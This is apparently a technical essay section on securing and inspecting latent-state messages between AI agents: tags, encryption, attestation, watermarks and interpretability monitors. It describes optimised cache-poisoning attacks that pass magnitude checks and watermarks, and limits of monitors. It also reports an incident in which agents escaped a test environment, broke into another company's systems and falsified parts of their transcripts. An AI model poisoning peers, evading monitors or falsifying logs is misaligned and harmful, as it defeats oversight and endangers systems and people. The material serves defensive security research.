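The number of possible keys determines how long it would take to try them all, but an attacker can work much faster if some property of the message stays the same under every key. Newspaper puzzles that replace each letter with another have 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits, yet people solve them by hand because the letters that replace common letters are also common. An attacker can similarly use the sorted coordinates of a shuffled state, or the lengths and angles of rotated states, because the transformation leaves them unchanged. A designer therefore has to show that the transformation preserves nothing an attacker could use, even when the attacker chooses the messages.

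Newer schemes are designed to remove more of this structure. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present AloePri in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*. AloePri replaces each token with another according to a secret table, and hides the table by adding noise to the model's weights and transforming them. On a model with 671 billion parameters, it reduced accuracy by at most 3.5%, and the attacks they tried recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. They also prove limits on how much information leaks, which goes further than counting keys. But their recovery figures, like Centaur's, cover only the attacks the designers chose to run.

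| What the outsider has | What they can recover | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of text embeddings from an unknown encoder, and another encoder | Topics, some names and other details | Jha and colleagues and Dar matched 82–100% of passages between encoders with different base models. Results were much worse for medical records. |
| States from a small private autoencoder, with no known messages | Unknown | The tests of vec2vec and mini-vec2vec covered only single vectors for whole passages. |
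| All the states of a text at one layer, and the model's weights | Usually the exact text | Thomas and colleagues recovered at least 99.7% of prompts from two models. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered up to 97.5% of short passages from GPT-2 small. |
| The same, but with coordinates and token order shuffled | Usually the exact text | Thomas and colleagues recovered 97.6–99.9% of prompts. |
| Shuffled states with a little added noise, and the weights | Very little with the attack tested | Thomas and colleagues tested one model and expect that better attacks may exist. |
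| KV-Cloak caches, the weights, and their own prompts under the same secrets | Every token in each complete block, with the order left to guesswork | Yi and colleagues tested 3,000 prompts on 11 models. |
| The same, after the secrets change | Almost nothing until they repeat the attack | Yi and colleagues recovered 0.4% of tokens from 602 prompts. |

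## Protecting messages with integrity tags and encryption

A state sent between models is a string of bytes, so standard cryptography can protect it like any other data. This protection doesn't rely on the models having different coordinates, so better translation methods can't weaken it.

### How an integrity tag works

The sender computes an integrity tag, or message authentication code, using a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver recomputes the tag from the received message and discards the message if the two tags differ.

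Dang, in *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, specifies the US standard, which builds the tag from a hash function. A hash function such as SHA-256 condenses any amount of data into 256 bits, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same result. For a key $K$, padded to a fixed length, and a message $m$,

$$\mathrm{HMAC}_K(m)=H\big((K\oplus a)\,\|\,H((K\oplus b)\,\|\,m)\big),$$

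where $H$ is the hash function, $a$ and $b$ are fixed public constants, $\oplus$ flips the bits of $K$ wherever the constant has a one, and $\|$ joins two strings.

The outer hash blocks an attack on the simpler tag $H(K\,\|\,m)$. With SHA-256, someone who sees this simpler tag can compute valid tags for certain longer messages that begin with $m$, without knowing $K$. That would make it a poor choice for protecting KV caches, which grow by adding entries at the end.

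Changing one bit of the message changes the tag unpredictably, and an attacker without the key has one chance in $2^{256}$ of guessing the correct tag. A plain hash would not protect the message, because an attacker could alter the message and hash it again. The tag can't prove to a third party who made the message, since the sender and receiver have the same key. Proving that requires a digital signature, which the sender makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

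### What the tag has to cover

A tag protects only the data used to compute it. A state's bytes don't indicate where the state belongs, so the sender should include that information when computing the tag.

| Field | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|
| The state's bytes | Change the numbers |
| Sender | Pass off one agent's state as another's, if they share a key |
| Receiver | Redirect a state to a different agent that has the key |
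| Session and message number | Send an old state again |
| Model version | Have the receiver load a state from before an update changed the coordinates |
| Layer, and whether the numbers are keys or values | Swap two blocks of the same size |
| Tensor shape, number format and token positions | Make the receiver read the same bytes as different numbers |

The number format matters because the same bytes can represent different numbers. The bytes 3F 80 mean 1.0 in bfloat16 and 1.875 in float16, two common 16-bit formats. *VRMaaS* (2026), a system for proving which model computed a score, deals with a similar problem for weights. It identifies each block of weights by a single hash of the model, layer, role and shape, so that nobody can attach a proof about one model to a different model.

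The sender also has to join the fields unambiguously. If it simply concatenates them, sender "agent1" in session "23" and sender "agent12" in session "3" both become "agent123" and get the same tag. Writing each field's length before the field prevents this.

### A replayed state

Suppose an agent called Timetable sends a state to an agent called Planner in session 4107, and the state conveys that the ferry leaves at nine. An attacker records the message. In session 4108 the ferry leaves at ten, but the attacker intercepts Timetable's new message and sends the recorded one in its place.

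| Field | Recorded message | What Planner expects |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Timetable | Timetable |
| Receiver | Planner | Planner |
| Session | 4107 | 4108 |
| Model and layer | Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | Qwen3-4B, layer 20 |
| Shape | 6 × 2,560 | 6 × 2,560 |

The genuine tag matches the recorded fields, but Planner rejects the message because the session number is wrong. If the attacker changes 4107 to 4108, the tag no longer matches. Without a session field, Planner would accept the old departure time, because Timetable produced that state and tag.

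The session number doesn't stop an attacker from sending the same message twice within session 4108. To prevent this, each message also needs a number that Planner accepts only once. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence for text messages between agents and tools that uses timestamps and one-time numbers. The whole defence, including its other filters and checks, added at most 8.3 milliseconds per message.

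### Tagging the text or the state

In their proposal to use weights as a key, Okatan and colleagues attach the tag to the original text, so the receiver can check it only after decoding. With a tag on the state itself, the receiver can reject an altered message before its model processes it, and decoding errors can't make an unaltered message fail the check.

Okatan and colleagues also allow a signature in place of the code, but this would let an eavesdropper test guesses about the text, because anyone with the sender's public key can check a signature. A code with a secret key prevents this, though equal texts still get equal tags unless the sender includes something that changes, such as a message number.

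A tag on the text confirms that the receiver ended up with the right words, which a tag on the state cannot do. A sender can use both, with the tag on the text inside an encrypted message. But many latent messages, such as the steps that LatentMAS agents compute without writing tokens, have no original text to tag.

### Altered caches behind plausible text

Brito and Baquero (June 2026) studied how altered states can affect a group of agents. A planner sets out what evidence a question requires, and several specialists each read a different part of it. Each specialist sends a coordinator a short written statement and its KV cache, which covers its prompt and five further latent steps. The coordinator then answers the question.

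The main test used Qwen3-4B on 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark in which no single agent has all the evidence. The coordinator's answer exactly matched the reference on 22 questions (33.8%) with caches and 15 (23.1%) with the written statements. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from −1.5 to 23.1 percentage points. The gain was much clearer on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, where caches scored 45.0% and written statements 24.4%. The written statements were short, though, so longer ones might have narrowed the gap.

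For each question, they then altered one specialist's five latent steps and left its written statement unchanged. They also tested a magnitude check, which rejects a specialist if its keys are more than 1.25 times the typical size of the others'.

| Change to one specialist's latent steps | Exact match | Caught by the magnitude check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | – |
| Random numbers | 0% | 65 of 65 |
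| Multiplied by eight | 0% | 65 of 65 |
| Random direction, normal size | 35.4% | 0 of 65 |
| Steps from another question, normal size | 33.8% | 0 of 65 |
| Optimised to cause errors, normal size | 7.7% | 0 of 65 |

One bad specialist could therefore ruin every answer while its written statement looked normal. A verifier that read only the statements helped little. With random numbers in the cache, exact match was still only 15.4% after the verifier removed suspect specialists. When specialists also gave false statements, the verifier rejected 33 of the 65 that did so, but also 89 of the 188 honest ones.

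The magnitude check caught the crude attacks without rejecting any honest specialist, but it missed the optimised one completely. That attack is demanding because the attacker needs the coordinator's weights and must optimise separately for each question. Changes optimised for a neighbouring question lowered exact match only to 24.6%. A trained detector also failed once the attacker optimised against it as well. Exact match was then 9.2%, compared with 10.8% when the researchers dropped specialists at random.

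Two of the changes in the table didn't hurt accuracy. One of them swapped in latent steps from another question, which works like a deranged message. The coordinator probably got most of its evidence from the part of the cache that covers the specialist's prompt, which these attacks left intact. Random numbers seem to have done damage because of their size, not because they removed information.

### An HMAC for the cache, and its limit

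Brito and Baquero turned to authentication because they could not reliably recognise bad caches. They compute an HMAC with SHA-256 over a *manifest* containing the specialist's identity, the session, the model, a hash of the written statement, the tensor's metadata and a hash of the cache. Including the statement's hash stops an attacker from pairing an honest statement with a different cache. The manifest does not include the receiver's identity, which matters little with a single coordinator, but if several receivers share a key, an attacker could redirect a cache from one to another.

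The check accepted all 774 unaltered payloads and rejected all 295 altered ones. This mainly tested the bookkeeping, because the earlier runs had saved only metadata, not the caches. In separate tests on actual tensors, the check also detected a single changed value, a wrong session and a wrong key.

When a check fails, the coordinator can either ignore the specialist or use the specialist's written statement in place of the cache. On HiddenBench, ignoring the specialist gave 33.8% exact match and using the statement gave 18.5%. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the scores were 45% and 46%, respectively. An attacker on the link can still withhold evidence by corrupting messages, since a tag detects alteration but can't repair it.

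The more serious limit, which Brito and Baquero state explicitly, is that a compromised specialist can correctly tag a harmful cache. The tag therefore stops the attacks in the table only when someone else alters an honest specialist's cache after the specialist has tagged it.

### A watermark inside the cache

*KVMARK* (November 2026) hides a mark in the cache's numbers instead of attaching a tag. Each agent has a secret key, which selects 16 of the 128 coordinates at each layer, separately for keys and values. The key also generates a pseudorandom sign $\sigma$, either +1 or −1, for every head $h$, position $s$ and chosen coordinate $j$. The sender adds a small amount with that sign. For the values at one layer,

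$$\tilde V_{h,s,j}=V_{h,s,j}+\alpha\,\sigma_{h,s,j}.$$

The strength $\alpha$ for values rises from 0.003 in the first five layers to 0.15 in the last twelve, because values in Qwen3-4B get much larger with depth. For keys, $\alpha$ is 0.3 in every layer.

To check a cache, the system's operator multiplies the chosen entries by the same signs. This turns the mark into $+\alpha$ everywhere, while the cache's own numbers get random signs and largely cancel when the operator averages across heads. The score is the cosine similarity between the result and a constant vector, averaged over all layers and over keys and values. The operator accepts a cache if the score exceeds 0.01.

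The test used four LatentMAS agents and 500 GSM8K problems, which gave 1,500 handoffs. Every genuine cache scored at least 0.291 with the right key, and no cache scored above 0.0070 with a wrong one. Across four benchmarks, the mark changed accuracy by +0.4, +1.2, +0.5 and −2.0 percentage points, all within sampling error.

The mark thus distinguishes a key holder's cache from anyone else's. As a test for tampering, it fails with this threshold.

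| Cache | Score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Rounded to eight bits | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Noise added to the values | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Steered with the DiffMean attack | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Strong noise added to keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0% |

All the altered caches score above 0.01, so the operator would accept them. The paper reports that it detected all 1,500 handoffs under such attacks, but "detected" here means finding the mark, not raising an alarm. A higher threshold wouldn't fully solve the problem. DiffMean, which adds the average difference between attacked and clean caches, destroyed accuracy but left a higher score than harmless rounding did, so any threshold that rejected it would also reject the rounding.

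Locating the altered layers has a similar weakness. When the researchers added noise to the values at layers 19 to 35, the average score fell at all 17 of those layers and at none of the other 19. But they compared each altered cache with its own unaltered version and averaged over 500 questions. A receiver has only the cache that arrived, so the operator would need reliable baselines for each layer. At layer 19 the average fell only from 0.136 to 0.122, and scores might vary too much from message to message for such a small drop to stand out in a single one.

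To prevent replays, KVMARK can derive the watermark key from a hash of the question as well as the agent's own key. This reduced successful replays from 500 of 500 to 1 of 500. But if two users ask the same question, the key is the same and an old cache would pass, unless the key also depends on a session number.

The watermark is also currently slow to embed. Embedding took about 224 milliseconds for 14 tokens, and the time grows in proportion to length, so a cache of 1,900 tokens could take about half a minute. According to the paper, batching on a graphics card should reduce this substantially. A current processor can compute an HMAC over a cache of that size in well under a second.

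### Does the watermark cover compromised senders?

In KVMARK's threat model, every agent receives its key at the start, so a compromised agent can mark a harmful cache correctly, just as it can tag one correctly. KVMARK nevertheless claims to close the gap that Brito and Baquero left, arguing that a compromised sender cannot mark a cache without the secret key.

The paper addresses this by checking the marks of earlier agents too. In LatentMAS, each agent adds entries to the cache without changing the old ones, so the first agent's mark should still be there at the end. When the second agent replaced its input with its own cache, the first agent's mark was detectable in only 3 of 500 cases, compared with 500 of 500 normally. The check therefore catches an agent that discards earlier work, but an agent that keeps its input and adds harmful entries passes every check, which the paper lists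 as a limitation. An agent that also altered the earlier entries moderately might pass too, given how well the mark survives noise.

Ordinary tags can do the same job more strictly. Each agent tags the entries it adds, and the operator checks all the tags at the end, so any change to an earlier agent's entries, however small, causes a failure. The watermark is more useful when something between the agents has to convert the cache, for example by rounding its values to fewer digits, because it survives changes that would break an exact tag.

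### Limiting what the receiver can learn

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a cache, but the legitimate receiver sees everything in it, including private details from the sender's prompt. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, train a transformation that the sender applies to its cache before sharing it. A second network acts as an attacker and learns to reconstruct the private input from the transformed cache. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the agents' task and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ the attacker's reconstruction error, the transformation learns to minimise

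$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}},$$

while the attacker minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$. A larger $\beta$ favours privacy over usefulness.

In a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of privacy violations, the attack success rate fell from 87.1% with ordinary caches to 21.6%. Task accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 71.0%, and helpfulness from 0.78 to 0.71. Adding noise instead reduced helpfulness much more, to 0.285, and left attack success at 33.2%. Training agents to keep private details out of what they write made little difference to attacks on the caches, which still succeeded 84.5% of the time.

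One attack in five still succeeded, so a sender should not rely on this transformation for secrets that must never leak. The threat model covers attackers who train a decoder on shared caches, a different method from the token-by-token search that recovers text from ordinary states. If the receiver doesn't need a detail, it is safer to leave it out of the sender's prompt.

### Encrypting to one receiver

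A sender can encrypt a message with an endpoint's public key so that only that endpoint, which holds the matching private key, can read it. *RFC 9180* (Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues) describes a standard way to do this, called hybrid public key encryption.

1. The receiver generates a key pair, publishes the public key and keeps the private key.
2. The sender uses the public key to create a fresh secret, along with a wrapped copy that only the private key can open.
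3. The sender derives an encryption key from the secret and uses it to encrypt the state. The encryption also produces a tag over the encrypted state and the fields that stay readable, such as the session and the tensor shape.
4. The receiver unwraps the secret, checks the tag, and decrypts the state only if the tag is correct.

Encryption that includes such a tag is *authenticated encryption*. An eavesdropper learns the size and timing of a message but not its contents, and another agent that receives it by mistake can't read it. The sender uses a fresh secret each time, so the same state looks different each time it is encrypted. With common settings, this adds less than 100 bytes, which is trivial even for a short message.

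The basic version doesn't show who sent the message, since anyone can use a public key. RFC 9180 offers three variants that do, based on a secret shared in advance, the sender's own private key, or both. *Hybrid Public Key Encryption* (Bhargavan, Lipp and Wood, 2026), a draft intended to replace RFC 9180, lists only the shared-secret variant in its abstract. A builder starting now would do well to plan on a shared secret or a separate signature. An attacker can also resend an entire old message, so the receiver still has to check the session number.

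### Tying the key to particular weights

Encryption restricts a message to whoever has the private key, but the key holder can process it with any model. If the sender wants only one set of weights to process the message, something has to connect the key to those weights, and hardware attestation can do this.

It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, part of a computer that the processor isolates from the operating system and even from the machine's owner. The processor measures the software inside by hashing it, then signs a report containing that measurement and a random number chosen by whoever requested the report. The random number prevents anyone from presenting an old report as new.

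*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such environments to assure users that the model they are talking to has passed an audit. The same approach would suit latent messages.

1. The environment starts from a published software image and generates a fresh key pair inside.
2. It loads the model, hashes the weights, and stops if the hash differs from the expected one.
3. The processor signs a report containing the software measurement, the public key, the weights' hash and the sender's random number.
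4. The sender checks the report and encrypts the state to that public key.

If the hardware and software work as intended, only an environment that has loaded the right weights can decrypt the message. The software must also keep the private key and the decrypted state inside that environment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that evidence of what an environment has loaded also depends on an up-to-date list of approved software and on trust in the hardware maker. Researchers have found ways to attack these environments, so a builder needs to keep the firmware current.

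The cost depends on the hardware. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an ordinary processor for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics card without protection. The same kind of processor cost $2.61 without the protected environment, so protection roughly doubled the cost, while using a processor instead of a graphics card raised it about 22 times. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with graphics cards that support attestation. *KNOX* (2026) already uses such cards to link each recorded output to the hash of the weights and the input that produced it.

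Attestation on the sending side would also reduce the risk from compromised senders. It could show that a cache came from the stated weights and input, so an agent couldn't edit its cache before tagging it without being detected. An attacker who controls the input could still produce a harmful cache that passes attestation, for example by planting a false document among the sender's evidence.

### Copied, fine-tuned and quantised models

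Keeping the key separate from the weights makes theft less damaging, because a thief who copies the weights gets a working model but can't decrypt anything. If the weights were the key, the thief could read every message, past and future. The method of Long and colleagues makes the theft itself harder. It uses random invertible maps to keep changing the coordinates at the boundaries between a network's parts, so parts copied at different times don't fit together.

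Fine-tuning changes a model's hash even if it alters only one weight. The sender then won't encrypt to the new version until somebody approves its hash, even though the fine-tuned model might still be able to use the old model's states. A matching hash doesn't guarantee that the receiving model can read a particular sender's states, so that still has to be checked with a cross-decoding test.

Quantising a model's weights also changes their hash. Schnabl and colleagues therefore quantise the weights inside a protected environment, which then publishes a signed statement linking the original hash to the new one.

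The sender should round a state before tagging it, and tag the bytes it actually sends. An exact tag made from a 16-bit cache fails if anything later rounds the cache to eight bits, even though accuracy may not suffer. If a relay has to do the rounding, it must check the old tag and make a new one, which means trusting it with a key. A receiver also can't check a tag by recomputing the state from the sender's prompt on different hardware, because small rounding differences would produce a completely different tag.

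### Threats and measures

| Threat | Measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider reads messages on the link | Authenticated encryption to the receiver's key | Message size and timing |
| An outsider alters a state | A tag on the bytes sent, or authenticated encryption | The outsider can still block messages |
| An outsider replays an old state | Session and message numbers under the tag | Both ends must keep track of the numbers |
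| An outsider redirects a state to another agent | The receiver's name under the tag, or encryption to its key | A receiver can forward what it decrypts |
| The receiver loads a state at the wrong layer or in the wrong format | Model, layer, shape and number format under the tag | A correctly labelled state may still be unreadable |
| The receiver forges a message and blames the sender | A signature by the sender | Theft of the sender's private key |
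| A compromised sender creates a harmful state | Attestation of the sender's weights and input | Harmful inputs, and states that are misleading but genuine |
| A later agent discards or alters earlier agents' entries | A separate tag on each agent's entries | An agent that keeps them and adds harmful ones |
| The legitimate receiver learns private details | Leaving them out, or a trained transformation of the cache | About one attack in five succeeded against the transformation |
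| The receiver runs a different model | A key that attested hardware releases only to the right weights | Hardware flaws and trust in the maker |
| A thief copies the weights | Message keys kept separate from the weights | The thief can still run the model |

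## Translating latent messages into text for inspection

Tags and encryption protect a latent message from outsiders, but they don't help a developer see what two agents are sending each other. If the agents exchange text, the developer can read the log or have another language model scan it for signs of trouble, but a log of latent states contains only numbers. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Exchanging states instead of text removes some of that evidence.

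A tool for reading one model's states usually fails on another's, for the same reason a decoder does. Suppose an inspector wants to flag every message whose first number is above 2, and builds a detector for model A that checks whether the first coordinate of the state is above 2. For the message (3, 1), A's state is (3, 1) and the detector works. Model B's state for the same message is (−1, 3), so the detector misses it. B's state for the harmless message (0, −3) is (3, 0), which the detector wrongly flags. Rotating B's states into A's coordinates fixes both errors. Language models need a similar step, according to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), which says that an affine map must be fitted before one model can describe the states of a model from another family.

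### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a state $h$ and computes

$$p=\sigma(w^\top h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. To detect toxic language, for example, one collects states from toxic and harmless texts and fits $w$ and $b$ to separate them. A probe is cheap enough to run on every message, but it answers only the question its builder thought of. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, object that an output of one number or one token limits the behaviours a probe can capture.

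An inspector can use a *sparse autoencoder* without choosing a question in advance. It approximates each state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Training adjusts the dictionary to reconstruct the states as accurately as possible. A person then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and works out what they have in common, such as mentions of nationalities. The dictionary may lack a feature for what the inspector most needs to find.

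### Natural-language autoencoders

A *natural-language autoencoder* describes a state in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built several at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Each has two parts that start as copies of the model under study.

1. The *verbaliser* takes one state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
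2. The *reconstructor* gets only the description and tries to produce the original state.

If $V$ is the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2 .$$

The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The trained autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the states.

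This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two parts could develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. They later paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a private code.

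The descriptions have helped to explain real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its states mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In another test, automated auditors without access to the training data tried to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditors succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in under 3% without them. A sparse autoencoder revealed individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

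A description can also be fluent but wrong. One description of a state from a poem about a carrot quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Reconstruction is only a weak check on a single claim. On average, deleting true claims from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to rely on in any one case. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

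### Reusing the tools on other models

Kim and colleagues tested all three kinds of tool through the Universal Activation Bus, which translates models' states into and out of a common space. They trained the probes and the sparse autoencoder on states from the four models used to build the space, then applied them unchanged to OLMo-2-7B, which was added later. They also reused an existing natural-language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The bus translated each state into Qwen2.5-7B's coordinates, and the autoencoder's verbaliser then described it.

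| Tool | Measure | Original four models | OLMo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine probes | Average AUROC | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.963 for probes fitted to each original model separately |
| Sparse autoencoder | Overlap of active features between two models | 0.591–0.614 | 0.602–0.613 | About 0.001 by chance |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Descriptions classified correctly into nine kinds of text | 88.2–94.4% | 84.9% | 95.3% for Qwen2.5-7B's own states |

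AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The sparse autoencoder used 32 features for each state, and an overlap of 0.6 means two models shared about 24 of them.

The tools carry over, but some of the tests were easy. The toxic examples came from online comments and the harmless ones from news articles, so the probe could have reached its perfect score on OLMo by distinguishing comments from news. It scored 0.863 on emotion, where both sets of examples came from the same collection.

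The descriptions almost entirely lost one category of OLMo's text, sentiment. The classifier recognised only 3 of 50 sentiment examples from their descriptions, although the probes could identify sentiment in the common space. Kim and colleagues think the information disappeared during translation or description. Yet OLMo had the best average reconstruction score of the five translated models, so an inspector who checked only that score would have missed the loss.

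A classifier can label descriptions accurately even if they don't preserve the content of the messages. The same kind of classifier scored only 79.6% when trained and tested on the original texts, probably because the verbaliser describes each kind of text in more consistent words than the texts themselves use. The descriptions often changed details. For one health article about cancer prevention, the description of Llama's state was about ageing and cancer, that of SmolLM2's was about prostate-cancer imaging, and that of OLMo's was about a debate over cancer and diet. An inspector would learn that the message concerned cancer but could not rely on the rest.

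### A shared reader with an adapter for each model

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model, the reader, to answer questions about other models' internal states. An adapter turns a single state into several vectors that form part of the reader's input. The adapter first learns to help the reader reproduce the text that led to the state. The adapter and a small set of weights added to the reader are then trained together on questions such as "What was this person's profession?" To read another model's states, one can keep the reader fixed and train only a new adapter.

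This approach can be used on models that the bus excludes. Gemma-3-4B failed the bus's linear screening test, but with Qwen3-4B as the reader, answers about its states scored 0.354 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.369 for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the approach needs a separate adapter for each layer, and the adapters are much larger. The one for the Llama model has about 241 million parameters, while an adapter pair on the bus has 13 to 25 million.

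The answers are still poor evidence of exact content. On questions about facts in texts of at most 64 tokens, the same reader scored 0.265 for Llama's states on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. When Zhao and colleagues removed the adapter's output, the trained reader still did fairly well on classification but much worse on facts and summaries, so some of its classification score came from learning what answers usually look like. Anyone using such a reader should also check that its answers change when it is given states from other messages, as in the deranged-message test.

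### States that were never text

The tests above all used states computed from ordinary text. Latent messages may instead contain states from steps without any text, as in LatentMAS, or vectors whose meaning depends on the adapter that reads them, as in Gazzaev and colleagues' channels. A verbaliser trained on ordinary states might describe such messages fluently, but the inspector would have no original text to compare with the description.

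A KV cache is harder to inspect because these tools read hidden states, not keys and values. Even if an inspector also had the hidden states, a natural-language autoencoder would need about 950,000 tokens to describe one layer for a 1,900-token message, compared with about 32,000 for StateBridge's 64 states. The inspector would have to choose a sample of the states and could miss the part that mattered.

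The token-by-token search described earlier works better if a message includes states computed from text and the inspector has the sender's weights. However, it recovers only that text, not anything the sender computed in later latent steps.

An inspector can also test a description by changing a fact in the sender's input, as Gazzaev and colleagues did to test their messages. If the description gives a ferry's departure time as nine, the inspector can change the time in the sender's input to ten and check whether the description and the receiver's answer both change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description more directly, by editing it. In a description of a model's state partway through writing a poem, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made related edits, then used the reconstructor to turn the edits into a change to the state. The model switched to the new rhyme in roughly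 half of their attempts.

### Reading tools in production

Anthropic already monitors its models in production with tools that translate their internal activity into text. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) says these tools form the basis of production monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

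I expect the same tools to work less well on a channel between different developers' models. Anthropic has full access to its own models and can train a reader for each one. An outside inspector may have to translate the states first, which adds another source of error.

### Binding a message and inspecting it

Decoder binding conflicts with inspection because a state that other models' tools cannot read is also unreadable to the inspector's tools. If the inspector can fit a translation from paired examples, so can an attacker with similar examples. Encryption avoids this conflict because the sender can use coordinates that the inspector's tools can read and let only key holders see the numbers.

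One option is to give the inspector a key. With ordinary encryption, the sender can encrypt each message for both the receiver and the inspector with little overhead, but anyone who stole the inspector's private key could open every recorded message. The arrangement is worse if the weights are the key, because the inspector then needs the decoder, which also makes it possible to forge messages, and needs a new copy after every retraining. In both cases the key gives access only to the latent state, which the inspector still has to interpret.

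A second option is to log a text copy of each message. Writing the copy takes time, which may cancel the latent channel's speed advantage, and the copy may not match the state. Brito and Baquero's altered caches, for example, came with harmless written statements. If the state comes entirely from text, the inspector can run the logged text through the sender's model and check that the result closely matches the state. For latent steps, the inspector can rerun the sender from its logged prompt, but this only confirms where the state came from, not that a written summary of it is accurate.

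Developers could instead require every model to send its messages through a shared interface such as the bus, so that one set of tools can read them all. They would have to design the system this way from the start. The interface excludes models that don't fit the common space and discards some detail from the others' messages. Because outsiders could learn the same coordinates, the messages would also need encryption. A sender could still encode information in the common space in a form that the tools miss.

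The alternative is to keep the agents' messages in text. A log then contains everything that passed between them, and people can search it years later without the original models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI concluded that its monitor for written reasoning, which was not running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Investigators later relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written.

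Text is not a complete safeguard. METR, one of the groups that investigated the incident, found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Developers therefore need to store logs where agents can't edit them. Written messages can also carry hidden signals, as in subliminal learning, and may not reveal why an agent sent them. But an inspector can read the same words the receiver does, without trusting a translation. I think text is worth the extra time for agents whose mistakes could do serious harm, unless the latent channel sends only states that an inspector can recompute from logged text.
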